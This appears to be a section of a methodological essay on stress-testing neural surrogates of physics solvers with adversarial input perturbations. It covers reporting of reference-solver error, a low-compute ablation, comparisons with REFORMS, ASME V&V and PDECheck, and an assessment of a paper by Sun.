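> We tested one trained surrogate on 40 random starting states from its test set. All errors are root-mean-square differences over a 64 by 64 grid, in kelvin. The search maximised half the squared difference between surrogate and solver at the perturbed state. The solver, which also produced the training data, used a 64 by 64 grid and 1-second steps. For scoring, we solved again at each final state on a 128 by 128 grid with 0.5-second steps. The two solutions differed by 0.12 K on average and 0.24 K at most. Assuming second-order convergence and a safety factor of 1.25, the finer solution's error is about 0.05 K on average and 0.10 K at most. A third grid, used at five of the states, gave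 observed orders of 1.9 to 2.1. The search kept the solver's derivative through all 60 steps. The surrogate rounds its input to 0.01 K, which we kept in the forward pass and replaced with the identity function in the backward pass. The budget was a root-mean-square change of 0.5 K (32 K in the Euclidean norm over the grid), which matches the uncertainty of the tank's sensors. Every perturbed state kept the wall temperatures fixed and stayed between 10 and 90 °C, but six contained ripples too fine to last in a real tank. We ran projected gradient ascent for 100 steps of 0.025 K, from the original state and from five random ones, and kept the best state visited. The 240 runs took 10 hours on one GPU. In three runs the solver failed to converge, and we scored the best state it had solved. A gradient-free search found a larger error for one starting state, and we used that error. The mean error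 was 0.20 K on clean states and 0.38, 0.63 and 1.10 K under attack at budgets of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 K. At the largest budget, errors ranged from 0.5 to 2.4 K. Leaving out the six states with fine ripples lowers the mean to 1.02 K and does not change the largest error. A finite-difference check failed at one state, where the gradient was 8% too small. After allowing for reference error, the worst-case error is at least about 2.3 K for one starting state and at least about 1.05 K on average, and we have no upper bound.

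Suppose the team drops the solver's derivative from the search and finds a largest error of only 0.9 K. Or suppose it keeps the derivative but uses a 32 by 32 grid with 2-second steps for both search and scoring. The grid spacing and time step are then four times those of the original scoring solver, so a second-order error is about 16 times as large, up to 1.6 K. The last row combines both shortcuts.

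| Version of the test | Largest reported error | Reference error | Claim for that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 2.4 K | 0.1 K | At least about 2.3 K |
| No solver derivative | 0.9 K | 0.1 K | At least about 0.8 K |
| Coarse reference | 2.9 K | 1.6 K | At least about 1.3 K |
| Both shortcuts | 1.2 K | 1.6 K | No lower bound from the attack |

The coarse reference gives the largest reported error but supports a much weaker claim than the full test. If the team didn't estimate the reference error, it could say only that the surrogate and solver differed by up to 2.9 K. With both shortcuts, even a perfect surrogate could have produced the reported error of 1.2 K.

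### A small ablation

A team that can't afford the full gradient on every input can run it on a few. The procedure is short:

1. Choose about five inputs at random before looking at any results.
2. Run the cheap search and the full-gradient search on each, with the same budget, number of steps and starting points.
3. Score both in the same way, against the solver at the perturbed input.
4. Divide the sum of the full-gradient errors by the sum of the cheap ones, and publish all the individual pairs.

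Suppose the tank team's low-compute search finds errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 K on five states, and the full gradient finds 0.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.9 K. The ratio of the summed errors is 5.5/2.3, or about 2.4. The ablation also improves the main result, because its 1.9 K error replaces the low-compute search's 0.9 K as the largest found and raises the claim from 0.8 to 1.8 K.

The team shouldn't multiply its other errors by 2.4 and call the results lower bounds. The ratio varies between inputs, so five inputs measure it too roughly for that, though they are enough to show that the stop-gradient search misses a lot. In Sun's Burgers tests at a budget of 0.5, the full-gradient search found three times the mean squared error that the stop-gradient search found. With five inputs instead of 50, the standard error of the full-gradient mean alone would be about a third of that mean, so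 the ratio could easily come out at 2 or 4.

The ratio also depends on the budget and the surrogate, as it did in the Burgers and Darcy tests. Each surrogate in a comparison therefore needs its own ablation, run at the same budget as the main result.

In Sun's Navier–Stokes setting, a 50-step stop-gradient attack on 20 inputs would take about half an hour, as would a full-gradient attack on five. Running both would take about half as long as a full-gradient attack on all 20.

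If the solver has no adjoint, the team can confine both searches to the strengths of ten waves and estimate the solver's term by central differences. This takes 20 solves per step, or 1,000 for a 50-step search, which is about half an hour per input at two seconds per solve. The ratio then applies only to perturbations made from those ten waves.

### Three existing standards

The REFORMS checklist, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, covers research that uses machine learning to draw scientific conclusions. Its 32 questions, in eight groups, range from the study's goals and data quality to reproducibility, uncertainty and the limits of the findings. One group concerns leakage, where information about the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is. A robustness study needs all of this. But the checklist has no specific items for an attack's search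 objective, its gradient paths or the numerical error of a reference that the tester recomputes for each input, so a study could answer every question and still use a fixed label on a chaotic system.

Engineering standards deal with reference error more directly. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, published its V&V 20 standard in 2009 for comparing simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer with experiments. The comparison error E is the simulated value minus the measured one. Its uncertainty combines three parts: the numerical error of the simulation, the uncertainty in its inputs and the uncertainty in the measurement:

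u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

The error of the simulation's underlying model then probably lies within E ± u_val. Suppose a simulation gives 105 and the experiment gives 100, with uncertainties of 2, 1 and 2. Then E is 5 and u_val is 3, so the model error is probably between 2 and 8.

The same reasoning supports reporting a surrogate's error together with the reference error, but an attack needs a stricter formula. Adding squares assumes the errors are independent, so that they partly cancel. An attack searches for inputs where surrogate error and solver error add up, so subtracting the whole reference error is safer. The ASME standard also assumes the engineer has already chosen the conditions to compare, and it has no procedure for finding the worst ones.

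PDECheck is closest to the present problem because it tests learned simulators directly. It measures ordinary prediction error, physical violations and whether one long prediction agrees with two shorter ones. It also has a test of how the surrogate responds to a perturbation. For a perturbation δ, let r_F be the change in the surrogate's output and r_R the change in the reference. The response error is

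‖r_F − r_R‖ / ‖r_R‖,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A perfect surrogate scores zero, however sensitive the system is, so this measure avoids the main fault of the output-change objective.

The response error can miss an error that is the same before and after the perturbation. Shikhman tested a deliberately faulty model that adds the same amount to the field everywhere. Its prediction error was 7.9%, but its response error was practically zero because the added amount cancels in the subtraction. A second faulty model, which returns its input unchanged, scored perfectly on the test that compares one long step with two short ones, but it had a response error of 3.8 and a prediction error of 7.3%. Prediction error exposed both faults, so it belongs in the report alongside the response error.

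PDECheck requires the user to supply both the perturbation and the matching reference solutions, and it doesn't search for harmful perturbations. None of the five external datasets in the study includes such solutions, so the results for this test come from systems with known formulas. An attack could find the perturbation, a solver could compute the reference solutions, and PDECheck could do the scoring.

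The software also calculates how far the reference itself violates a physical law, but it doesn't estimate how far the reference is from the true solution. The reference's violation is still a useful baseline for judging a surrogate's. For a magnetised fluid, the reference had a mass-balance error of 0.0041 in one eighth of the domain, and one surrogate had an error of 0.0039. Because the surrogate's error is no larger than the reference's, the measure can't show that the surrogate violates conservation of mass.

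### How Sun's paper measures up

By these standards, Sun's disclosure is unusually thorough on the search and weak on the reference. Sun scores every attack the same way in the main comparison of search objectives, and states this. For Navier–Stokes, a timing table lists 17 versions of the search and marks which solver paths each one keeps, blocks or approximates.

The corresponding table of errors covers only seven versions. The search that blocks every solver path isn't among them, so a reader can see how much time it saves but not how much error it misses. One of the seven is labeled "all D to W", which doesn't appear in the timing table. The label probably means that the search blocks the derivatives of all nine input fields and keeps those of the target.

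The normalisation is harder to follow because the caption of the main comparison describes every figure as a norm, but the figures for Burgers' equation are sums of squares. At the largest budget, the full-gradient entry for Burgers' equation is 0.7262. A later table gives the mean squared error for the same attack as 7.092 × 10⁻⁴, defined as the sum of squared errors divided by 1,024, and multiplying by 1,024 gives 0.7262. The Navier–Stokes figures in the main comparison do seem to be norms. Squaring one of them, 126.8, and dividing by the 65,536 grid points gives about 0.25, which fits the mean squared errors reported elsewhere for those inputs.

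This affects comparisons between systems. At the largest budget for Burgers, taking the square root reduces the solver-referenced search's advantage over the fixed-label search from a factor of 8 to 2.8, similar to the factors for Darcy flow and Navier–Stokes. The ranking of the searches stays the same.

Sun reports unfavourable results in detail, including the inputs on which the full gradient did worse than a partial one and the familiar Burgers inputs on which random training did better than full-gradient training. The Navier–Stokes training study first summarises 402 shifted datasets, on which the error fell by an average of 0.046. On the 80 datasets left out of that summary, it rose by an average of 0.142. Over all 482, it fell by an average of only 0.015. The paper gives all three numbers and the rule for leaving datasets out, so readers can choose which number to use.

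Sun gives the solver's grids, time steps and stopping tolerance, but doesn't estimate the resulting error. For Darcy flow, these settings are enough to rule out the iterative solver's stopping tolerance as a significant source of error. The solver stops when the residual is below 10⁻⁵. Even if this tolerance is relative to the Euclidean norm of the equation's right-hand side, which is 83, the residual is at most about 0.0008. The error in the solution is at most the residual divided by the system's smallest eigenvalue, which is at least about 59. Apart from rounding, the iteration therefore adds an error of at most 0.000014, less than a thousandth of the surrogate's clean error of about 0.02.

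That calculation doesn't cover the 85 by 85 grid, where a flipped point is only one grid point wide. Solving again on a finer grid with the same material map would give an estimate. One solve on the 85 by 85 grid takes about 0.01 seconds, so checking 20 attacked inputs would take a few seconds even if each finer solve took ten times as long.

### Does this cost too much?

Most of the items need no extra computing, which matters because a long list of requirements could discourage testing, especially by small teams with slow solvers. The specimen statement is less than two pages long, and much of it could come straight from the settings file.

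The main extra computation is the finer solve at the attacked inputs. For Sun's Navier–Stokes tests, halving the grid spacing and time step would make each solve take about eight times as long, or 16 seconds. Checking all 20 attacked inputs would take about five minutes, compared with two hours for the full-gradient attacks.

The objection is stronger for solvers that take an hour per run and have no adjoint. A team with such a solver may be able to run only a low-compute search and score only a few inputs. It can still publish a valid result by making a smaller claim and writing "not estimated" where it has no figure. Sun did something similar with training. Full-gradient training for Navier–Stokes would have taken about 21 hours per pass through the data, or 446 days for 500 passes on one GPU. Sun therefore reports six rounds and doesn't present them as a full comparison of training methods.

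The effort should also depend on how people will use the surrogate. ASME's V&V 40 standard, written for medical devices, ties the amount of evidence to how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A surrogate that suggests designs for later simulation may need only an attack that takes little compute and an accurate label. One that replaces the simulation in a safety decision needs the full gradient, a reference with a known error and, where possible, an upper bound.
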